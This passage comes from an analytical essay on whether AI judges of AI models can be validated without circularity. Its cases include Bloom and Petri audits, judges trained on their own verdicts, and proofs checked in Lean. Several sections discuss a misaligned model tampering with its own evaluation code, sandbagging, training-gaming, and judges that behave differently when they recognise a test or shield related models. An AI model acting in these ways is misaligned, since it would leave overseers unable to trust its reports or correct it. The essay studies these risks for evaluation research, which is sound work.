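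In experiments, the savings were usually below the limit. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible saving for three judges on MMLU, the test of general knowledge. The saving exceeded a factor of two only when a leading model of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When GPT-4 judged conversations in another test, the best possible saving stayed below two for all six models being judged. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), a language model's preferences correlated only weakly with people's, and the standard correction brought only a marginal improvement.

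The error-rate method has a stricter requirement. With unlimited verdicts, it beats the labels alone only if ρ² is above one half, which the theorem rules out under its condition. Lee and colleagues compared seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, with votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. None was accurate enough for the method to do better than human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier task.

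The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than doing the task, because the judge can then be more accurate than the target model. Dorner and colleagues also mention tasks with plenty of data for training a specialised judge. For most other uses, a laboratory should expect AI verdicts to reduce the labelling it needs by less than half.

### Labels that only look independent

Everything so far assumes that the labels are true and don't depend on J. Labels that people sign off on are often less independent of J than they look.

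*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) used a 54-item test of code quality. Human experts scored 15 of the items, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. As the paper acknowledges, its agreement figures therefore mostly measure how well a judge matches another model, and every model involved came from one family. The estimators above could still use the 39 model labels as verdicts and correct them with the 15 human scores, but the result would have the uncertainty of a sample of 15.

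Human raters may also see the judge's verdict before they give their own. For *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), one of the researchers rated 65 transcripts for how openly the target model expressed awareness that it was in a test, while reading every AI judge's verdict and justification. Claude Opus 5's scores correlated with these ratings at 0.815 when it judged only that trait, and at 0.763 when it scored about forty traits at once. The comparison between the two setups may be fair, since the rater saw verdicts from both. But the rater may have been persuaded by the judges' arguments, which would have raised both correlations by an amount that can't be determined from the scores alone. Rating the transcripts before reading the verdicts would have avoided this problem without extra work.

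*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) warns that as AI judges replace human raters, people may gradually stop collecting the human ratings that could have served as a reference. The labels left over would describe only older models.

### Items with more than one reasonable label

Even independent people can't supply the correct label if there isn't one. Suppose the target model breaks a test, repairs it, and reports only that all tests pass. Whether this is deceptive depends on how we read the instructions, and a careful rater may think both labels are reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. It differs from ordinary disagreement, in which each rater thinks only one label is right.

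Most validations force raters to choose one label, which hides whether raters disagree with each other or each think several labels are reasonable. For example, two transcripts could both be labeled "deceptive" by 60% of raters and "honest" by 40%, even if every rater is sure of their answer on the first transcript and thinks both labels are reasonable on the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, in their model of how raters choose, we can recover what raters consider reasonable from their forced choices only if the task tells them what to do when several labels fit. One way is to add a third option for cases where both labels are reasonable.

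The alternative is to let raters select every label they consider reasonable, and to compare the judge with those sets. Whoever uses the judge can then decide how to treat borderline cases. A laboratory that sends flagged transcripts to human reviewers may want J to flag anything arguably deceptive. A laboratory that uses J's flags as penalties in training may want J to flag only the clear cases.

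This choice can change which judge looks best. In one of Guerdan and colleagues' experiments, eight models judged whether comments were toxic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first and Mistral Small seventh when measured against forced choices, but Mistral Small came first when measured against the sets of reasonable labels, and Claude's consistency with human decisions was 30% worse. Across 11 rating tasks and nine models, the judge chosen by forced-choice agreement was up to 31% worse than the one their method selected.

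Human labels can remove the circularity from a validation and still leave it measuring the wrong thing. The forced choices in this experiment were outside evidence, since they didn't depend on any model being reliable, but they partly recorded how people break ties. A judge that breaks ties differently therefore scores lower, even if it is right about every clear case.

### Reference answers that a model helped to correct

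Human reference answers can also be wrong, and a model's answers may be what first exposes the error. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from physicists, each with a definite answer that is hard to guess. They initially marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, then went back to the physicists who had set those problems and found subtle errors in the human solutions. After the physicists corrected the errors, Astra's answer was right in every case, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

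Changing the answer key after seeing the model's answer, then using it to grade the model, can be circular, depending on what justifies the change. Here the model's answer gave the experts a reason to look again, but they relied on the physics to make the correction, so their derivation would still stand without the model's answer. The same is true when a program confirms a number, or when a log shows that a test failed. The correction is circular if the only reason for it is that the model gave a different answer, or that its explanation sounded convincing to someone who couldn't check it.

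A rater who changes a label after reading a log that J cited is relying on the log, like the auditor who suspected J. But if J outputs only that the target model's tone suggests concealment, a rater who changes the label is relying on J's judgment.

Corrections can mislead even when each one is right, if people look for errors only where the model and the answer key disagree. Suppose people label 1,000 transcripts and make 50 mistakes, and J makes 20 of the same mistakes plus 65 others. J matches 905 labels, so its apparent accuracy is 90.5%. The evaluator rechecks the 95 mismatches and corrects the 30 labels that were wrong. J now matches 935 labels, so its apparent accuracy rises to 93.5%, although its true accuracy is 91.5%. The gap comes from the 20 shared mistakes, which the evaluator didn't recheck because J and the labels agreed. Reviewing only the mismatches can raise J's score but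 never lower it. Rechecking a random sample of the matches too would let the evaluator estimate how many shared mistakes remain.

The danger is smaller for the physics problems because two wrong calculations rarely produce the same long number unless they contain the same error, while two wrong yes-or-no verdicts on the same item always match. A risk remains because some of the physicists used AI tools when solving their own problems, and a human solution and a model's might both misapply the same published formula.

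In a larger review of this kind, reported in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists examined 308 apparent errors by models on six physics tests. They attributed 194 to faulty questions or reference answers, 95 to the grading, and only 19 to the models. On four of the tests, they looked only at questions where the grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol, so the review could not find wrong answers that the grader had accepted on those tests.

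The physicists handled a fifth test, CritPt, differently. Its official solutions weren't available, so they derived their own for 56 of its 70 problems, regardless of what the models had answered. GPT-5.6 Sol's reported score on all 70 had been 32.3%. On the 56, it scored 82.6% against the new solutions before anyone repaired a question. The missing 14 problems can hardly explain a gap this large. This is the best evidence in the study, because people worked out the reference answers themselves and could have found that the model was wrong.

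### From tasks people can check to tasks they can't

The physicists could redo the calculations, but people have no comparable way to check some of J's transcripts. A random sample of the transcripts people can check is therefore not a random sample of all of J's transcripts.

Suppose 60 of 100 deceptive transcripts are short enough to check, and J catches 42 of these, or 70%. If nobody can check the other 40, J's overall catch rate could be anything from 42% (if it misses all 40) to 82% (if it catches them all). More labels on short transcripts would make the 70% estimate more precise, but they wouldn't narrow this range. Narrowing it requires a reason to think that J performs similarly on the long transcripts.

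The trained lie detectors that Hopkins and colleagues tested give some reason for doubt, since they had little advantage over prompted models on unfamiliar kinds of lies. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats a trained judge's performance on new questions as something to test separately.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) is an influential discussion of this step. A safety case, already used in several British industries, is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm. Clymer and colleagues expected that AI systems would eventually become too complex for people to assess, and that developers would have to defer to AI advisers about whether other systems were safe. Developers would first need to show that the advisers were trustworthy. But they could test the advisers only on tasks that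 people can evaluate, and they would want advice on questions that people can't, such as whether thousands of pages of research show that a system is safe.

Their proposed solution is also called bootstrapping, but it differs from Roxanne's procedure. Developers start with a weaker AI system that they have good reason to trust, use it to help build and check a slightly stronger one, and repeat this until they reach systems far beyond human ability. No single step takes a system far from the tasks on which someone has tested it. In one version, developers make each step by running more copies of a trusted system or running it faster. Clymer and colleagues rated the practicality of this kind of deference as only moderate, and thought it would probably need advances in reading a model's internal workings.

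Having each system check its stronger successor is much better than checking a fuel gauge against its own readings, because each check can fail if the weaker system finds a fault in the stronger one. But outside evidence enters only at the start and supports each later system less. If each system has a 95% chance of being trustworthy given that the one before it was, the tenth successor has about a 60% chance. People can estimate the 95% from the early steps, where they can still check the results, but they have to assume it holds for later ones.

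Small steps can also hide a large change. An audit the size of the evaluator's can't tell a 5% false-alarm rate from a 6% one. If the rate rose by one point at every step, each system would look fine compared with the previous one, yet the rate would go from 5% to 15% in ten steps. Comparing every system with the first set of outside labels would reveal the drift, but only on tasks that people can check. And if a system shares a blind spot with its successor, it will approve the successor's mistakes there, as related judges do.

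The chain is most convincing when people can still check some results at every level, even if slowly. A long piece of technical work may be impossible to assess in a day but easy to assess a year later, once the product has worked or failed. Such results come too late for the decision at hand, but they can show how far earlier advice deserved trust. If no results will ever be available, the argument depends entirely on the assumption that trustworthiness carries over.

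### Judges that recognise a test

The inference from checked to unchecked transcripts can fail even when the two sets are equally difficult. It assumes that J judges both sets in the same way, but a judge that detects a test may judge the checked transcripts differently.

Suppose J catches 90% of deception when something about the transcripts marks them as a test, and 60% in ordinary use. The evaluator runs J on 1,000 test transcripts that outside labels correctly identify as deceptive, and it catches 900. Her 95% interval for its catch rate runs from 88% to 92%, which excludes the 60% rate in ordinary use. Collecting more test transcripts would only make her more confident in the wrong figure. The labels give her outside evidence about how J performs on tests, but she has no evidence connecting this to how it performs in ordinary use.

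The corrections described earlier fail for the same reason. Lee and colleagues assume that a judge's error rates are the same on the labelled set and on the rest, on the grounds that people normally use the same model and prompt for both. But the same model with the same prompt can still respond to a difference between the two sets. Training might have made J more careful with material that resembles a test, even if J has no aim of deceiving its evaluators.

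Models sometimes express awareness that they are being tested, which is what the rater of the 65 transcripts was looking for in target models. Judges' verdicts also seem to depend on more than the output being judged. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, judges' ratings shifted when they had information about the other agents involved, and different judges shifted in opposite directions. *Context Over Content* (2026) is closer to this problem. It examines whether judges change their verdicts when told what those verdicts will mean for the model they are judging, and whether their written reasoning would reveal the change. If it doesn't, an evaluator can't learn from J's explanations whether J behaves differently in tests.

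Choosing an audit's sample after the judging is done protects against a judge that behaves differently when tested. The evaluator in the first example drew her 200 transcripts at random after J had judged all 10,000 in ordinary use. J couldn't have treated the 200 differently, because nobody had chosen them yet, so her estimate holds for the other 9,800 even if J can recognise a test. A laboratory that tests J before putting it to use doesn't have this protection. Sampling afterwards also doesn't help with transcripts that nobody can label, since an audit can't include them.

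## Validation designs from practice, sorted into vicious and benign

Few real validations are as clean as a random audit against logs, or as empty as a judge marking its own work. Most use AI-derived evidence at some steps and outside evidence at others. A circular validation is vicious if it gives no support for the judge's reliability, and benign if it uses AI-derived evidence and still gives some. The earlier arguments suggest four questions for telling them apart:

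1. Could the procedure have given a bad result if the judge were bad? If not, it is a no-lose investigation.
2. Would the evidence repeat the judge's errors? Labels from a related model often do.
3. Does anyone already doubt the judge in the respect under test, or should they? On Bergmann's account, a source under serious doubt can't clear itself.
4. Does the outside evidence cover the same task and conditions as the use?

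A validation procedure that could not have produced a bad result is worthless, whatever the other answers are. Repeated errors weaken a validation by an amount that is sometimes measurable. Doubt about the judge matters only where the evidence relies on the judge's own verdicts. A mismatch in conditions limits where a good result applies.

### Judges trained on their own verdicts

A judge can learn from its own verdicts and still face a fair test. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, trained a judge at Meta without human preference labels. Their method runs in rounds:

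1. A model answers an instruction that a person wrote.
2. The model then writes a similar but different instruction and answers that one well. This answer should be a poor reply to the original instruction.
3. The current judge (another model in the first round) compares the two answers 15 times.
4. The researchers keep one verdict that picks the intended winner. If there is none, they drop the pair.
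5. They train a fresh copy of the starting model on the verdicts they kept, and this copy judges in the next round.

The intended winner comes from how the pair was built, so the judge isn't simply agreeing with itself. But sometimes the "poor" answer is really the better one. The filter removes such a pair only if the judge recognizes this in all 15 tries, so every mislabeled pair left in the training data is one the judge also got wrong at least once.

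We can check against human labels whether this did any harm. After five rounds, Llama 3 70B's score on RewardBench, a test of judges, had risen from 75.4 to 88.3. The same model trained on human-labelled comparisons reached at most 87.0. On MT-Bench, agreement with people's preferences between answers rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%, and it was 77.5% after the fourth round. On a third set, with human ratings, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 71.0%.

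The validation is benign for the claim that the judge picks the answers people prefer, because a judge that had learned its own mistakes could have scored worse on the human labels. The size of the improvement is harder to interpret. There may have been little room to improve on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scored only 79.1%. The judge may also have improved mainly on the sort of pair it trained on. Its largest gain on RewardBench, from 58.9 to 84.2, was on hard chat questions, and a natural way to make a comparison hard is to include a tempting answer that misses the question. If Wang and colleagues had tested the judge only on new pairs from their own recipe, a good score would have shown that it had learned the recipe, including its errors.

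Human judgment also entered at the start, so "without human labels" describes only the last stage of training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a starting model whose preferences already roughly match people's. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* makes a similar point about judges that learn from GPT or Claude models, which themselves depend heavily on human annotation.

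In 2026, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* described a loop that revises the judge's prompt instead of retraining the model. The researchers ran the judge on items labelled by experts, studied where it disagreed with the labels, revised the prompt, and repeated this for six rounds. Revising a prompt this often on the same items may overfit it to them. Testing on new items would reveal the overfitting, but better labels wouldn't fix it, so it isn't circularity. The loop would become circular if a related model replaced the experts, because each revision would then move the judge closer to that model.

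The more serious weakness is that the best evidence about the judge comes from a task it is rarely used for. Nine of the paper's ten test suites involve legal and commercial documents, which make up most of the real use, but only the code quality suite has human scores that allow a continuous comparison. Having lawyers score a sample of contract reviews would fix this.

Philosophers would disagree little as long as the laboratory keeps the human labels. Even Romanchuk and Bondar, who regard AI judging of AI as circular, count new observations as support. If the laboratory dropped the human labels and scored the judge against its own verdicts, Alston could still say that the record justifies trust if the judge is reliable, while Cohen and Titelbaum would say that it justifies nothing.

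### Test cases with a planted flaw

Another way to test a judge is to create the losing answer on purpose. The person who plants a flaw knows where it is, so the label doesn't depend on anyone's ability to find it. This works only if the planting succeeds, and the method makes a difference. When Wang and colleagues asked a model for a bad answer, the resulting judge scored 80.7 on RewardBench, compared with 83.8 when they used the altered instruction.

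People can check such labels cheaply. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), models wrote test questions and their labels, and paid raters agreed with 90% to 100% of them. This agreement is good evidence that the labels are right, but it doesn't show that the questions cover what matters.

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, planted flaws in whole models. Bloom is a tool from Anthropic in which one model invents scenarios, a model plays them out with the target model, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for a named behaviour. The researchers gave Claude models instructions to show one of ten odd habits, such as growing steadily peppier or forming emotional bonds with users. They ran 50 conversations with each altered model and 50 with its unaltered counterpart. Neither the judge nor the model running the conversations saw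 the instructions. In nine of the ten cases, a clearly larger share of the altered model's transcripts scored 7 or more.

The test could have failed, because a judge that couldn't recognise the habits would have found no gap between the altered and unaltered models. The actual judge found no gap in the tenth case, self-promotion. Gupta and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the unaltered model promoted itself about as often as the altered one. This explanation is fair because it rests on that evidence. But a laboratory that investigated only its failures, and found an excuse for each, would make the test impossible to fail.

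The labels, however, apply to models, not to single transcripts. Suppose an altered model shows its habit in 80% of conversations and the unaltered one in 10%. A judge with J's error rates, which catches 60% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, would flag 49% of the first model's transcripts and 10.5% of the second's, a large gap even though it misses 40% of cases.

The scores also depend on the model that runs the conversations. When GPT-5 ran them, the gap for the peppy habit was about 1 point on the 10-point scale, compared to about 6 for other models. A small gap may therefore mean the test never elicited the habit, rather than that the judge missed it.

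Planted flaws do not closely resemble the flaws people worry about. A habit that comes from a plain instruction is probably easier to spot than one that arose in training, and none of these models had a reason to hide its habit. Instructing some of them to conceal it would make the test harder and more relevant. On Norton's view of induction, the laboratory would still need a particular fact that links planted flaws to natural ones. A reliabilist could say that a judge that detects natural flaws gives justified verdicts whether or not anyone has that fact, but the laboratory ran the test to find out whether the judge detects them.

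### Auditing tools and human ratings

Anthropic's other auditing tool, Petri, looks for a broader range of misconduct. An "auditor" model plays out scenarios with the target model, and a judge model scores the transcripts. Anthropic first demonstrated Petri on 14 models, using 111 starting instructions that covered behaviour such as deception and excessive agreement with users. It has since used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, so the accuracy of judges like these matters to release decisions.

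Gupta and colleagues compared scores from 11 possible judge models for Bloom with human ratings of 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours. They used Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two sets of scores rank the same items, with 1 meaning identical order. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest correlation at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75.

Gupta and colleagues finished the judge's instructions before they labelled the 40 transcripts, so they couldn't have tuned the judge to those labels. But they had refined the instructions by studying the failures of Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, and they think this partly explains why those two did best. The comparison is therefore unfair to the other nine models, but the score for Opus 4.1 with these instructions is still valid.

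Forty transcripts is a small sample. If we treat it as random, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.75 to 0.92 for Opus 4.1's ranking correlation. With only three or four transcripts per behaviour, the result can't show that the judge is good at scoring any particular one. A ranking correlation also ignores the level of the scores. A judge that scored everything two points too low would rank transcripts almost perfectly but miss every case that people scored 7 or 8. Gupta and colleagues checked for this by sorting scores into low, medium and high. Opus 4.1 and the human raters agreed best at the two ends, and the few large disagreements showed no systematic error.

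So the comparison is benign for the claim that Opus 4.1 ranks simulated transcripts much as people do. It doesn't show whether simulated transcripts are like real ones. Researchers at Anthropic measured this by giving a judge a real transcript and a simulated one and asking which was real. The correct answer is on record. In scenarios that tempt the target model to cheat the scoring of its work, the simulated transcript passed as real 4.6% of the time. This rose to 32.8% when the auditor had real instructions, tools and code to work with.

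A bad judge would make the simulations look better here, because a judge that guessed would pick the simulated transcript half the time. But this judge picked it only 4.6% of the time at first, so it could tell the difference, and the later rise probably reflects better simulations. In very high-stakes or implausible scenarios, better surroundings helped less because the task itself revealed the simulation.

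Target models may also notice that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more for evaluation awareness, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. A score of 6 means that readings of the model's internal states link a belief that it is being tested to a concrete choice. These scores also came from a judge model. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little estimate of how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If the change is large, human ratings of audit transcripts could confirm every score without showing how the model behaves in ordinary use. Human ratings of a random sample of real sessions would address this.

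Under Bergmann's criterion as well as Cohen's view, developers who have never doubted a Claude judge's scores for Claude models still need the human ratings, because the experiments on shared errors give them a reason to doubt a judge that is related to its target.

### Models that work on their own evaluations

Anthropic disclosed in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that staff had used the model extensively to debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic warned that a misaligned model, one with aims its developers don't want, could influence the infrastructure that measures it, and that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

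Anthropic judged that the risk was not significant for Opus 4.6 because models trained by its current methods are unlikely to have dangerous and coherent misaligned goals, and because it had found no evidence of such goals in this model. Only the second reason depends on these evaluations, since a misaligned model that had successfully tampered with them would also have left no evidence.

Suppose an evaluation would, without tampering, expose 80% of misaligned models and never flag an aligned one. An aligned model is then 1/0.2 = 5 times as likely as a misaligned one to get a clean result. If a quarter of misaligned models would tamper with the evaluation and escape detection, it would expose only 60% of all misaligned models, and the ratio would fall to 1/0.4 = 2.5. If every misaligned model would do so, the ratio would be 1 and a clean result would provide no evidence of alignment. The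 absence of evidence therefore supports Anthropic's conclusion only to the extent that tampering was unlikely to succeed.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 argues separately that the model is unable to undermine the alignment assessment, in part because it is unreliable on complex tasks. This is the right sort of argument because a reader can accept it without first assuming that the model is aligned, but it still needs evidence that the model wasn't deliberately underperforming. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, read an unredacted version of the report. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear and suggested further analysis in places. Outside readers can check the report's reasoning, but they would have to rerun the evaluations to find faulty code.

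People can make the arrangement benign for ordinary bugs by keeping a set of cases with known results and running them through the scoring code after every change the model makes. Code that recorded unreadable verdicts as "honest" would then fail at once, whoever wrote it. To guard against deliberate tampering, they would also have to keep those cases and the final version of the code where the model can't reach them.

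Philosophers would disagree about whether Anthropic's staff can rely on the clean result. Bergmann could allow it if the staff neither have nor ought to have serious doubts about the model, but he couldn't allow it for a regulator who is withholding judgment. Cohen would want the staff to have had a reason to trust the model before they got the result, and the argument from training methods might be one. But an alignment assessment is supposed to settle whether the model is misaligned, so the people running it have to treat that as an open question. They can't then cite the model's good character as a reason to trust the code.

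Models also review the written assessments. Before publishing its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic gave another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, a draft of the alignment section and access to most of the internal discussion. Staff found that, unless told not to, the model looked up its review of the previous card and produced a very similar one, which would have added almost nothing. Once instructed not to do this, the model described the draft as broadly accurate and reported no false statements. It also pointed out that no evaluation specifically tested for training-gaming, which means behaving well in training only because that is rewarded. Anthropic agreed that better measurements would be desirable.

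The reviewer's criticism is stronger evidence than its approval because anyone at Anthropic can check the criticism by looking through the list of evaluations for one that tests for training-gaming. But to accept that the draft left out nothing important, they have to trust the reviewer, which may share blind spots with the models that did the assessment.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also includes a review by Claude. It gives four grounds for thinking that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely: the alignment assessment, experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, and the details of how Anthropic trained the models in question. The other three limit the damage if the alignment assessment is circular, although experience with earlier models may rest partly on earlier assessments of the same kind.

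### Human raters with AI help

Petri's judges also select the most worrying transcripts for people to read. People can overturn false alarms, but they don't see misconduct that the judges scored as harmless.

AI summaries can hide a judge's misses even when people label every transcript. Suppose raters label J's original 1,000 transcripts from summaries that J wrote. J misses 40 of the 100 deceptive transcripts, and its summaries of 20 of those leave out the deceptive step, so the raters label them "honest". Only 80 transcripts now count as deceptive. J flagged 60 of them, so its catch rate appears to be 75% when it is really 60%. A much worse judge would still have scored lower, so the test could have given a bad result, but the labels repeat some of J's errors where people have most reason to doubt it.

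The remedy is to have people read a random sample of the transcripts in full and label them before seeing any AI output. If unaided raters find deception in 10% of transcripts and aided raters find it in 8%, the summaries probably obscure some of the deception, given a large enough sample. AI help is much safer when raters can check it. For example, if a model points to step 212 of a log, the rater has less to read and can still look at that step.

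Barnett would let the raters trust their own eyes without testing them first, but would require a reason to trust the summaries. A reliabilist might answer that a label based on a summary is justified if the summaries are usually accurate. Most of the labels may be justified in this way, but the measured catch rate would still be 15 points too high.

### Proofs that a program checks

In mathematics, a model can write all the evidence without anyone having to trust the model. Proofs written in the language Lean are checked by a small program called the kernel, which accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) announced that Fable 5.2 had taken 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means translating it into a form that a program can check. The theorem states that no positive whole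 numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2.

This design does well on all four questions. The kernel rejects an invalid step even if the explanation beside it is persuasive. It isn't a language model and wasn't trained on the same text, so there is no reason to expect it to repeat the model's mistakes. The model's honesty doesn't matter, because a valid proof from a dishonest model is still valid. The kernel also checks the proof in question, not a sample of similar ones.

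The kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. If a model stated a slightly different theorem and proved that, the kernel would accept the proof. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is short enough for people to read, but other theorems depend on hundreds of definitions, and a laboratory might ask a second model whether the translation is faithful. That would bring back AI-derived evidence and the earlier questions about shared errors.

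The remaining philosophical dispute is whether deduction can justify deduction, since the kernel applies deductive rules. Papineau and Boghossian would both tolerate that circularity, and it is no particular reason to distrust proofs by AI.

Proofs checked in Lean can also help validate an AI judge that grades proofs in ordinary language, because they supply arguments known to be correct. They are less help in finding incorrect arguments, since a good argument may fail in Lean only because somebody translated it badly. To get incorrect arguments, the laboratory would have to plant errors and confirm that they are errors.

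### Ranking answers well and not being misaligned

The same validation can be benign for one claim about a judge, J, and vicious for another. Suppose J writes 500 pairs of answers, people choose the better answer in each pair, and J's choices match theirs in 425 pairs (85%). A laboratory might use this result to argue that J usually picks the better answer, or that J isn't misaligned.

| Question | "J usually picks the better answer" | "J is not misaligned" |
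|---|---|---|
| Could a bad judge have done badly? | Yes: a guessing judge would match about 250 pairs | No: a misaligned judge could match just as many |
| Would the evidence repeat J's errors? | Only through J's choice of pairs | Yes: J may have written no pair that would expose it |
| Is J already in doubt in this respect? | Perhaps, but people supplied the labels | Yes, if the test is supposed to settle the matter |
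| Does the evidence match the use? | Yes, if the pairs resemble real ones | No: J has nothing to gain from a false verdict here |

If a misaligned J would match 425 pairs as often as an aligned one, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the result gives no support for alignment. The laboratory could treat it as support only by assuming that J had written a fair test of its own motives. People could test J's alignment by writing cases in which a false verdict would serve some likely aim, such as protecting a related model from correction. They would mix these cases into J's ordinary work and label them from logs. If J let through more misconduct by related models than by unrelated ones, that would reveal a problem. A good result would count against that form of misalignment, but not every form.

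Laboratories also use comparisons between target models to support claims about how safe a model is. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 poses very low alignment risk because it had assessed Claude Fable 5's risk as very low and Opus 5 shows no new concerning alignment properties. The inference is sensible if the assessment of Fable 5 was sound. If both assessments relied on judges with the same blind spot, the comparison would carry the first assessment's error into the second.

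For example, suppose model A misbehaves in 10 of 100 sessions and model B in 20. A judge that catches 60% of misconduct and raises no false alarms will record 6 cases for A and 12 for B. It ranks the two correctly but makes both look safer than they are. Suppose model C misbehaves in 25 of 100 sessions, mostly in ways the judge misses. If the judge catches only 20% of these, it records 5 cases, and C ranks as the safest of the three although it misbehaves most. Human labels on a random sample of each model's sessions would show what share of misconduct the judge catches from each. Those shares need to be similar for the ranking to be reliable, and anyone who calls a model safe also needs to know how large they are.
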